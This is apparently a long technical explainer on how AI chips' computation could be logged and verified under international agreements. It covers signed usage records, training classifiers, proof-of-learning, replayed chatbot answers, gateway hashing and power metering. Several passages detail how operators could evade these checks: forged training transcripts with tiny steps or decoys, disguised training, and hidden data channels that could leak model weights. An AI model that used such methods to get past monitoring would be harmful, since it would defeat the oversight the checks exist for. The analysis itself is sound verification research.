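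These cases also don't show how owners would behave if the easy methods stopped working. When lorries changed from mechanical to electronic tachographs, convictions for tampering with the sensor signal or power supply rose tenfold. Hauliers who can disrupt the sensor with a magnet don't need to break the cryptography, but that could change if the second motion sensor makes magnets useless.

Operators of AI chips could afford to try both forging records and deceiving sensors. Hiding 5,000 chips for three months would conceal 10.8 million chip-hours, worth about $22 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Extracting keys from host processors takes about $1,000 of equipment, so if those processors sign the log, an operator might find forgery easier than deceiving every sensor. A government would have even more money and might not care about fines.

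Inspection would be easier for AI chips because there are few large operators. EU countries checked 4.7 per cent of drivers' working days in 2021 and 2022, while a treaty body could visit every declared cluster. But inspectors would also have fewer cases to learn from. Transport Engineer's *Do you feel lucky* describes British investigators and their colleagues meeting to share experience of switches hidden in key fobs or controlled by mobile phone. Once they know one haulier's trick, they can look for it in other lorries, whereas a verifier of AI chips might face a method that only one operator had used.

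## What an AI chip can report about its own work

An AI chip has dozens of sensors and counters, whereas a tachograph depends on one sensor on the gearbox. Data-centre staff already use the chip's readings to find overheated, faulty or underused chips. A usage log could use the same readings, but most of them pass through the operator's software first.

| Information | Route to the log | Who could alter it |
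|---|---|---|
| Identity | Attestation report, signed by the chip | Anyone who has extracted the chip's key |
| Firmware measurement | Attestation report, signed by the chip | Anyone who has extracted the chip's key |
| Utilisation (share of time busy) | Driver on the host, unsigned | The operator |
| Power draw and temperature | Driver on the host, unsigned | The operator |
| Clock speeds | Driver on the host, unsigned | The operator |
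| Memory in use | Driver on the host, unsigned | The operator |
| Data sent and received | Driver on the host, unsigned | The operator, who would also have to adjust the figures for the other end of the connection |
| Job name | Scheduling software on the host | The operator, who chose it |

The host computer controls the chip through a program called the *driver*. Whoever administers the host can replace the driver or change what it passes on. Monfared and colleagues claim that a privileged host can forge the counters of an H100, which has no sealed log. They did not test this, but it follows from the fact that the readings pass through the driver.

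Checking that the readings agree with each other won't expose every forgery. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could replay genuine readings from a permitted job, so they measure the chip's current with an external probe instead.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA first described Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a monitoring service that customers could choose to install to keep their chips running well. NVIDIA is now making the service compulsory for some foreign customers.

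An *agent*, a small program on each host, collects the data. According to NVIDIA's *data collection rationale*, it records the GPUs' serial numbers, the firmware and driver versions, and the machine's internet addresses. It then regularly reads clock speeds, temperatures, power, memory use, hardware errors and the amount of data moving between chips. It also measures what share of the time the chip is using its *tensor cores*, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI work. Separate figures for different number formats give some hint of the type of job. NVIDIA's list doesn't include a job's name, the model it runs or the data it uses.

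Some of the readings would need care in a usage log. For example, the agent reports the energy a GPU has consumed since the last driver reload, so the total can return to zero, unlike the turnover counter in an Austrian cash register.

The owner of the machine also controls the agent. NVIDIA's manual, *Usage*, explains how an administrator enrols a host, stops the agent or removes the host from the service. The administrator can also type in labels for a machine's group and zone. The agent sends its data using a login token stored on the host, and the manual does not mention the chip signing the ordinary readings.

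Fleet Intelligence obtains signed evidence about firmware. NVIDIA says the service compares each GPU's firmware measurements with reference values, daily or on demand. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so a cluster of H100s would send readings without this evidence. NVIDIA has published the code for the agent that sends these readings, so customers can see what data it sends. But the firmware check examines the GPU, not the agent, so it can't show that a customer is running the published version.

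None of this is a flaw in a maintenance tool, since an owner looking for faulty chips has no reason to falsify the readings, whereas an owner under investigation might have one.

### Firmware, activity and purpose

Suppose a chip's record for a ten-minute period lists approved firmware, 97 per cent utilisation and a job called "customer-support chatbot". The chip has signed the whole record, and nobody has stolen its key.

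*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the firmware entry covers only the software loaded at launch. The entry would therefore be the same for a chatbot and a prohibited training run.

Both jobs could keep the chip busy 97 per cent of the time, so the utilisation figure doesn't distinguish them. Only the job name describes a purpose, and the chip can't check it, so the verifier learns only what the operator typed, even if the chip signs the name.

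O'Gara and colleagues separate three tasks that a better record could help with: measuring how much computing took place, recognising what type of work it was, and verifying the particular model or data. For the first, they propose on-chip meters that count clock cycles or something similar, ideally inside a protected area, and a key that signs the totals. That would stop the host from altering the count, but even a correct count can't be used to determine what the computing was for.

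### Recognising training from nine counters

Training and answering queries put different loads on a chip. To answer a query, a model passes data forward through its network once for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Another step then makes the adjustments. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text.

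Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary counters can be used to distinguish training from other work. They read nine counters once a second: two measures of utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. Their 1,404 runs included 867 of training, 352 of models answering queries or doing similar work, and 185 of other computing, such as scientific simulations and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

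They used these runs to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts examples into categories. It combines 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the readings by a series of yes-or-no tests. From 30 seconds of readings, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on types of GPU that it had not been trained on, with over 99 per cent accuracy on each of the nine types tested.

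Disguised work was harder to recognise. The improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguised training when the disguise was new to it. The lowest results came when the person designing the disguise had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Once Rahman and Tajdari gave the classifier examples of a disguise, it caught every case. That helps a verifier only after somebody has discovered the disguise, and an operator who invents one has no reason to publish it.

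The classifier caught far more of the disguises that were spread across several GPUs, at least 99.6 per cent of them. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight GPUs at once, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work on thousands.

All these figures depend on the classifier receiving genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that an operator must be unable to switch off the counters, change their values or send invented ones. They call for a protected path from the counters to the monitor, signatures that prevent anyone from replaying old readings, and a secure start-up process that stops the operator from replacing the classifier. A cloud company could use the method on today's chips to monitor its tenants, because they don't control the host, but a verifier monitoring the cloud company itself would have to wait for new hardware.

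The readings would also make the log much larger. Nine readings a second for ten minutes make 5,400 numbers, or about 22 kilobytes at four bytes each, compared with 300 bytes for one of the example cluster's records. Together, all 100,000 chips would produce 311 gigabytes a day. The operator could store the readings on site and log only their hashes, or run the classifier on site and log its results.

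### Three thousand false alarms

Even with genuine readings, the classifier labelled 3.06 per cent of the non-training samples as training. If all 100,000 chips in the cluster were only serving a chatbot, and the verifier tested one 30-second sample from each chip every day, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips a day. Testing one sample for every ten-minute record would produce about 440,000 false flags a day.

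The chance that a flagged chip is hiding something depends on what share of all chips are doing so. The next table assumes one sample per chip. Its first three rows use the classifier's overall detection rate of 98.9 per cent, and the last uses its worst rate for a new disguise.

| Chips secretly training | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
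| 100 | 98.9% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 98.9% | 4,945 | 2,907 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 43% | 2,150 | 2,907 | 43% |

An inspector who visited flagged chips at random would quickly find hidden training in the last two cases. Even the total number of flags would look suspicious, since about 5,050 is far more than the 3,060 expected from an honest cluster. But the verifier would first need to know the normal flag rate for that operator's work, and a new chatbot could change that rate quickly.

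If errors were independent, requiring two positive samples before flagging a chip would leave about 94 false flags, and requiring three would leave about three. Repeat testing would probably help less than that, because a legitimate job that resembles training will still resemble it an hour later. The classifier gives a probability, so the verifier could instead require a higher one before flagging a chip, but it would then miss more hidden training.

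A correct flag may not indicate a violation either. Adapting a small model to a company's documents is also training, and most rules would presumably allow it. A verifier can use the classifier to decide which chips to ask about, but can't learn from it which model they are training.

### Certificates that cover the whole job

Baker and colleagues propose something stronger, a signed *workload certificate* that binds together a job's code, its input data and its output. For training, the certificate would state that this code and this data produced this model. For a chatbot, it would state that a particular model produced a given answer from a given question. In outline:

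1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training, and which parts of memory hold the model and the data.
2. The chips' system software compares that declaration with the code and with how data moves during the job.
3. The software signs a certificate covering the code, data and output, for example by signing their hashes together.
4. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure that no certificates are missing.

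In the second step, the chip's own software examines the claim before signing it, which distinguishes a certificate from a signed job name. This step is the hardest because the software has to recognise a model and its data even if the operator has tried to disguise them. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

The chip needs *secure boot*, which lets it start only with approved system software. On many chips the owner can turn it off. Here it would have to stay on permanently, or at least reveal any tampering, so that the operator couldn't secretly run the chip without the certificate software. The chip also needs a private key that the operator can't read. When a job uses many chips, each should check that the others are running the same software. Otherwise, an unmonitored chip could do part of the work.

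A certificate for every declared job still wouldn't rule out undeclared ones. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, which the verifier would compare with the number received. Each certificate could also state how much computing the job used. If the example cluster was running almost continuously but its certificates account for only 68.4 million of its 72 million monthly chip-hours, the missing 3.6 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips working all month. For this comparison, the verifier needs independent evidence that the chips were running, since the operator could claim that they were switched off.

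If the operator doesn't want to show anyone its code and data, confidential computing could let the verifier run agreed tests on them without seeing them, and the operator could limit the result to a pass or a fail. The verifier would learn more from these tests than from hashes, since a hash of the training data doesn't reveal whether the data broke a rule.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites early versions from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, which use confidential computing to create a credible record of how a model was trained. According to the paper, such software should be relatively quick to deploy, but it does not prevent a developer from using other software that produces no such record, and skilled attackers with physical access could probably defeat it.

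Certificates for individual answers are further off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found none at Amazon, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and placed them among technologies that need roughly five to ten years of research. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it later, but outsiders can't use those signatures to check which model produced an answer. The paper's ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of its 20 mechanisms and mostly agreed.

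Baker and colleagues see a deeper difficulty in relying on one chip both to do the work and to report on it. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, so its maker has a commercial reason to skimp on them. A verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chip, especially one based in a rival state. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so a security flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate monitoring devices and re-running parts of the work.

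### Timed challenges for chips nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that both the host and the GPU may be lying. Their verifier ignores the counters, sends the chip a task that nobody could have prepared in advance, and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer. They tested four types of task:

- *Hash puzzles* make the GPU search by trial and error for an input whose hash is below a set value. Solving times vary with luck, so the verifier needs many answers to draw a conclusion.
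- *Delay functions* are long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. They take a more predictable time because extra processors can't shorten the chain.
- *Matrix multiplications* occupy the tensor cores, so they are sensitive to the calculations that AI models depend on most.
- *Memory tests* check whether the GPU is still storing a large block of random data that the verifier gave it earlier.

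For the memory test, the researchers put 60 gigabytes of random data into an H100, which normally holds 80. The verifier asked at unpredictable moments, at most two minutes apart, for a hash that depended on that data and on a fresh random number. If the data had moved to the host's memory, the answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds late. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, some of the data no longer fitted and the answers slowed noticeably.

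This task would suit chips that are recorded as idle. An idle chip can spare 60 gigabytes of memory, but one that is secretly training a large model can't. A chip that is accurately recorded as serving a large model can't either, so the verifier would have to skip the task for that chip or use a smaller block. The other three tasks need less memory, but they use more power and slow down legitimate work when they run continuously.

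As with other puzzles, an operator might pause hidden work to answer a challenge in time. These pauses would greatly slow a large training run, because its chips usually have to work in step and a pause on one delays the rest. If each of 5,000 hidden chips received a challenge once a minute on average, the group would receive about 83 a second.

A slow answer shows that the chip was doing something else, so it can contradict an "idle" record, but it doesn't identify the job. Monfared and colleagues also stress that their measurements don't prove that a chip carried out any particular work correctly. They did not set thresholds for a suspicious delay or measure how often honest chips would fail. At one challenge a minute, the cluster would return 144 million answers a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce 144 false alarms a day.

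## Checking a logged hash by re-running the work

A verifier can identify a chip's job from the contents of its memory, which holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Shavit proposed that chips log hashes of these weights, and that operators later account for each hash by showing the training that produced the weights.

### Snapshots at random moments

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a *shard* of it, containing millions or billions of weights. Every training step changes them. Shavit's log works like this:

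1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly stops the chip's work.
2. The chip copies its shard to the host computer, and the operator has to keep the copy.
3. The firmware hashes the shard. It stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to the verifier's server.
4. Later, the verifier asks for the shard, checks it against the hash, and asks how the operator produced it.

Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an operator who knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model just beforehand and then put the real model back. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which would make 10,000 a day for the example cluster.

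Snapshots slow training and use storage. If 20,000 chips are training in step and each snapshot delays them all by a second, the run loses about 33 minutes a day. If each shard takes up 10 gigabytes, the cluster must store another 100 terabytes a day, compared with four gigabytes for its ordinary records.

The firmware also has to find the weights, because different programs keep them in different parts of memory. The operator could declare where they are, and the chip could log a copy of the running program so that the verifier can check the claim against the source code. More strictly, the chip could run only programs that a server trusted by the verifier has checked and signed. Without a check like these, an operator could point the firmware to a harmless model while training another one elsewhere in memory.

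AI chips also run climate models and other simulations, which have no weights to hash, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. He also wanted to spare teaching and small research projects the extra burden. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the log would not show what they ran.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates weight logging as medium in feasibility and one to five years away, and describes it as probably worth trying even on existing chips.

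### The training transcript

The verifier can't tell from a shard alone how large the model is or what data went into it. The operator therefore has to supply a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Developers call these copies checkpoints, but this section uses *saved copies* to distinguish them from a log's signed checkpoints. Small training runs need transcripts too, because the verifier can't tell from a shard how long the run was.

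A verifier can easily detect some false transcripts if the rules require every training run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produced from a short seed. The verifier can generate the same weights and compare them with the ones the operator reported. This catches an operator who claims that the trained weights in a snapshot were random starting values, or who presents one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

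The verifier could rule out more elaborate lies by repeating the entire run, but this would take as much computing as the original, so a practical check repeats only part of it.

### Proof-of-learning and its spoofs

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) describes such a check for settling who owns a stolen model. The rightful owner can produce copies saved during training, which a thief with only the finished model lacks. The verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next few training steps with the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two never match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference below a fixed tolerance. To save work, it checks only the largest changes between saved copies in each pass through the data, on the theory that forged sequences contain unusually large jumps.

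They tested this on small image-recognition models and measured the mismatch as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave a mismatch of about 0.001. Repeating an entire run on the simpler of two datasets gave about 0.96, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The saved copies therefore have to be close together.

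Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to forge a transcript. The forger invents the saved copies, then makes small changes to the training data until the data seem to turn each copy into the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that the other failed when the saved copies were close enough together. They then presented two cheaper attacks of their own:

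- *Tiny steps.* The forger invents saved copies along a straight line from a random starting point to the finished model, so close together that each gap is smaller than the tolerance. It claims to have trained with a learning rate near zero, which means that each step barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, and the result falls within the tolerance. This worked even against a verifier who checked every segment.
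- *Decoys.* If the verifier checks the five largest changes in each pass through the data, the forger computes five large changes honestly and invents the rest.

A verifier can counter forgeries that use tiny training steps by comparing each mismatch with how far the weights moved, as Fang and colleagues suggest. But they could not prove that this catches every forgery, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how training works.

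Choosing segments at random counters decoys. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to its saved copies of the model with a Merkle tree. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier repeats. After each pass through the data, the trainer can delete the saved copies that weren't chosen, which greatly reduces the storage needed.

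A verifier that selects segments at random can calculate its chance of picking one that the operator falsified. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 60, which takes 6 per cent of the original computation. If the operator forged 50 of the segments, the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the operator hid prohibited training in a single segment, the chance of picking it is 6 per cent.

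### Tying a model to its data

An operator hiding a prohibited run is a more dangerous forger than a thief because, as Shavit points out, the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than the original training cost. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for the operator's computing so that it has little left for forgeries.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme meant to make false transcripts harder to construct. The operator hashes all the training data together with a random number of its own, and the result is the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both. A forger can't design data to push the model in a chosen direction without knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches that data. Shavit's earlier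 proposal adds a time limit by having the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, so the operator can't build a transcript around a snapshot that the chip hasn't taken yet.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Language models predict text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If the transcript is accurate, the advantage on each part of the data should therefore be largest in the first copy of the model saved after training on that part.

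| What the operator does | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs together | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the data before the join |
| Invents saved copies | The copies have no advantage on the data that supposedly produced them |
| Leaves out some of the declared data | The missing items show no advantage |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights move further than usual, and repeating the segment gives a different result |

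Using a 1 per cent sample of the data, these tests took Choi and colleagues 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The effect was clearer in larger models, but the largest they mention had only about a billion weights.

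Undeclared data would worry a verifier most, and the memory test can't find it because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment, either 5 per cent computer code or 50 per cent more ordinary text, the weights moved noticeably further. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. An operator might also hide the extra movement by secretly lowering the learning rate.

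The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The operator can't commit to the data from those attempts in advance because it doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap because AI companies now rely on reinforcement learning to train their most capable models.

### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

The tolerance that forgers exploit exists because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 again and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

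A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel processes, and different types of GPU divide them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that software settings can make one type of GPU repeat its results exactly, but training on two different types still produces different models. *OVIG* (2026), another design for checking training, describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in systems optimised for speed.

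A verifier has to check the operator's stored shard against the logged hash, then compare that shard with the result of repeating the training, allowing for rounding. Hashing the repeated result and comparing it with the logged hash doesn't work, because even the smallest difference gives a completely different hash. The operator therefore has to keep the shards as well as the hashes.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between GPUs' results by having the trainer calculate with extra digits, round after each operation and record which way it rounded. Suppose the trainer's GPU gets 2.4998 where the auditor's gets 2.5001. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 2 and 3. If the trainer has recorded "down", the auditor also rounds down, and both continue from 2. This method produced identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, so the auditor could compare hashes. If the hashes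 of the final models differ, a binary search through the earlier hashes finds where the two runs diverged.

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding records took up about 20 megabytes per step for a small GPT-2 model and nearly 100 for an image model. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded rounding decisions in a step, but the trainer has to log nearly all of them because nobody can yet predict which ones the auditor will need.

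This storage would be a serious obstacle for large models. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, or about 39 kilobytes of rounding records per token. At that rate, the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' experiment would need about 340 terabytes. Randomly choosing segments and deleting the other records would help, but large models also do far more arithmetic per token than GPT-2. Using the same type of chip and the same software as the operator is probably less of a burden, although making the computation repeat exactly slows it down.

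### Replaying a chatbot's answers

Snapshots can also show which model a chip has loaded to answer users, but not whether that model generated the answers. To check this without workload certificates from the chip, the operator could log hashes of prompts and answers, and the verifier could re-run a random sample.

A chatbot's answers normally vary even when the prompt stays the same. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator also logs the seed for the noise, the verifier can reproduce the noise. Rounding still causes differences, because a server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered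 the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model together instead of generating the answer again. This makes better use of the chips, typically processing three to five times as many tokens a second as generation does. At each token, the verifier measures how far the logged token's score falls below that of the model's highest-scoring token. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible choices.

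Providers have a financial motive to cheat by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to cut running costs. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the 16-bit original, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. Detecting quantization of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An entirely different model should take fewer tokens to detect. A lightly retrained version of the declared model could be harder to catch, and the main experiments didn't test that case.

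Using different hardware weakened the check. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the method could reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the verifier's equipment matched the provider's, but not when the verifier had to accept results from several types of GPU.

A faster check uses *activation fingerprints*, compressed samples of the model's internal calculations. These exposed 4-bit quantization in as few as two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, because an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model afterwards and log the resulting fingerprint.

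Even replay with a seed leaves some room for hidden messages, since an intruder can choose between plausible tokens to encode stolen data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much can get through, and limited it to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for a model with 30 billion weights. If a data centre sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, at most 5 gigabytes of that could be hidden data, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days instead of one. The limit applies only to departures from the model's normal behaviour, so it doesn't cover a model trained to reveal its own weights.

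### What a match establishes

If a snapshot's hash matches the stored shard, and the transcript passes every test and leads to that shard, the verifier has good evidence that the declared training produced the weights on that chip at that moment. This isn't proof, because the tests catch only the forgeries that researchers have thought of. Shavit suggests verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will check it.

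A match doesn't show what the chip did before or after the snapshot. If a chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 90 per cent chance of taking none on a given day, so it could easily run a short undeclared job. A large run is harder to hide. If 5,000 chips secretly trained a model, they would take about 500 snapshots a day, and the operator would need a false transcript that fitted all of them. But chips that are exempt, unregistered or running altered firmware would take no snapshots that could expose the run.

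Replayed answers have the same limit. A thousand correct answers show that the declared model could have produced those answers with the logged seeds, but not that the chips did nothing else that day.

### Checking without seeing the weights

Repeating training requires the model and its data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Replaying answers also exposes users' conversations. Shavit therefore proposes a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both the operator and the verifier trust and that has no connection to the outside. The operator at first gives the verifier only hashes. Later, it loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which checks the transcript against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. The verifier can use the same cluster to test whether the training broke any rules, for example by measuring what the finished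 model can do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this arrangement should work for checking practically every property of a training run.

The trusted cluster might have to be large. For a 60-day run on 20,000 chips, repeating 60 of 1,000 segments would take 72,000 chip-days, or 72 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips. Choi and colleagues suggest having the operator repeat each chosen segment on its own chips and save more copies along the way, so that the verifier can check shorter stretches. If the verifier repeated one-tenth of each segment, the same cluster would finish in about a week, but a forgery could be in the nine-tenths it skipped.

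Both sides must also agree on whose chips to use and who guards them. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers on a separate verification server with its own isolated hardware and software. It can give up speed for security because it doesn't have to serve users.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* would avoid the need for a trusted cluster, because they let an operator prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system for language models took about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a server with eight H100s took to process the text. That system also proves a whole-number version of the model. The real model's rounding can lead it to choose a different token, in which case an honest operator can't produce a proof.

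Proofs of training take even longer to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million weights on 16 images. Their own method took 6 seconds on a similar task, but it requires an auditor who can see the data.

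## Looking for computation that was never logged

Re-running declared work can confirm that an operator did it, but not that the operator did nothing else. If the example cluster's operator logged 95,000 chips accurately and recorded the other 5,000 as idle while they trained a prohibited model, every hash, signature and re-run would still pass. The same would be true if the 5,000 chips were in a warehouse the verifier didn't know about.

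Baker and colleagues separate two problems. The verifier has to account for all the computing that chips do in known data centres, and it has to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Solving only one achieves little, because an operator with something to hide will choose whichever place is less closely watched.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

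An operator who trains a model in secret usually wants to use it somewhere else, so the model or its answers have to leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all the traffic at that point. Their Secure Gateway Device, which so far exists only as a design, would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world:

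1. The device overwrites any part of a message's header that the sender can choose freely, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the operator could hide signals in the headers or the timing.
2. It hashes the contents of each group of messages and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The operator stores the messages.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator loads the matching messages into a trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes and re-runs the work that supposedly produced them.

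The verifier would worry that a device built by the operator skipped some messages, and the operator would worry that one built by the verifier copied secrets. Cankaya and colleagues use *passive splitters* to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. These optical parts divide the light in a fibre into two beams carrying the same signal, and they run no software that could be hacked.

The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator has the original messages, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator's equipment controls when the hashes go out, which stops the verifier's processor from signalling through their timing. Another splitter after that equipment lets the verifier's side check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

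The overwritten headers need unpredictable values, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result to carry a message.

### What 3,200 challenges can find

If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, the chance that 3,200 challenges all miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96 per cent. The total number of records doesn't affect the result, so a large data centre needs no more challenges than a small one.

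But 0.1 per cent of a large data centre's traffic can be a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering queries at full capacity would send out at most 40 gigabytes a second, or about 3,500 terabytes a day. If the operator sent out a one-terabyte model and falsely declared it as chatbot answers, the model would make up 0.03 per cent of that day's traffic. If all the records are the same size, 3,200 challenges drawn from that day would have a 60 per cent chance of selecting part of the model, but the same number spread over a year would have only a 0.25 per cent chance. The verifier would need about 10,400 challenges every day to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

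The traffic estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes that the data centre wraps every token in 200 bytes of packaging. More efficient packaging would make the stolen model a larger share of the traffic and easier to find. Even at that estimate, the hard drives to store a year of messages would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

Genuine answers can also carry hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues' limit on this works out to about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. In their example, which assumes less traffic, the leak takes 200 days. Making answers exactly repeatable would close this channel. Cankaya and colleagues point out that in April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software that makes answers repeatable for a large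 model in commercial use, reportedly with little loss of speed.

The device misses any work whose results never leave by the monitored cables. An operator could train a prohibited model and use it for research inside the same building, or carry it out on a disk. An operator could also send out very short results by choosing when to fake hardware failures. With 200,000 GPUs, this could transmit about a kilobit a day, roughly a text message, which might be enough to report whether a secret experiment had worked. The design depends on guards to keep out other means of communication, such as radio. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest tapping the cables between chips to observe the work itself.

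### Counting operations by their energy

Unlogged computation uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. The verifier can put its own meter on the supply cable and compare the energy used with the energy the declared work should need. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much this comparison can reveal.

β (beta) is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, divided by the most operations the chip could perform in that time in its declared number format. If β is 1, the hidden work could equal the chip's full capacity in that format. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.

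The same amount of energy can power different amounts of computation, because some operations use more energy than others. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers, and multiplying short numbers takes less than multiplying long ones. On NVIDIA's A100, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to cause a lot of switching. For 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19.

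Suppose an operator declares 1,310 trillion 16-bit operations on an A100 over ten seconds, which is 42 per cent of the chip's maximum.

- The declared work could use anything from 1,440 to 2,870 joules. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator who uses cheap data has 1,430 joules to spare.
- The chip's idle power depends on its state, which adds up to 410 joules of uncertainty.
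- Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the spare 1,840 joules would pay for about 3,600 trillion of them. That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit maximum, and the operations would just fit into the remaining 5.8 seconds.

This is the worst case, in which every uncertainty favours the operator at once. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a schedule that a real chip could run. They compared an honest run on data that takes more energy to process with a run that did the same declared work on data that takes less, and used the energy saved for hidden operations. The cheating run's energy total was close enough to the honest run's to pass, and it hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity. The true maximum for that chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

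Further restrictions lower the upper limit. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it, and the last column applies β to the example cluster.

| Added condition | β | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has confirmed the declared number format | 1.16 | 116,000 |
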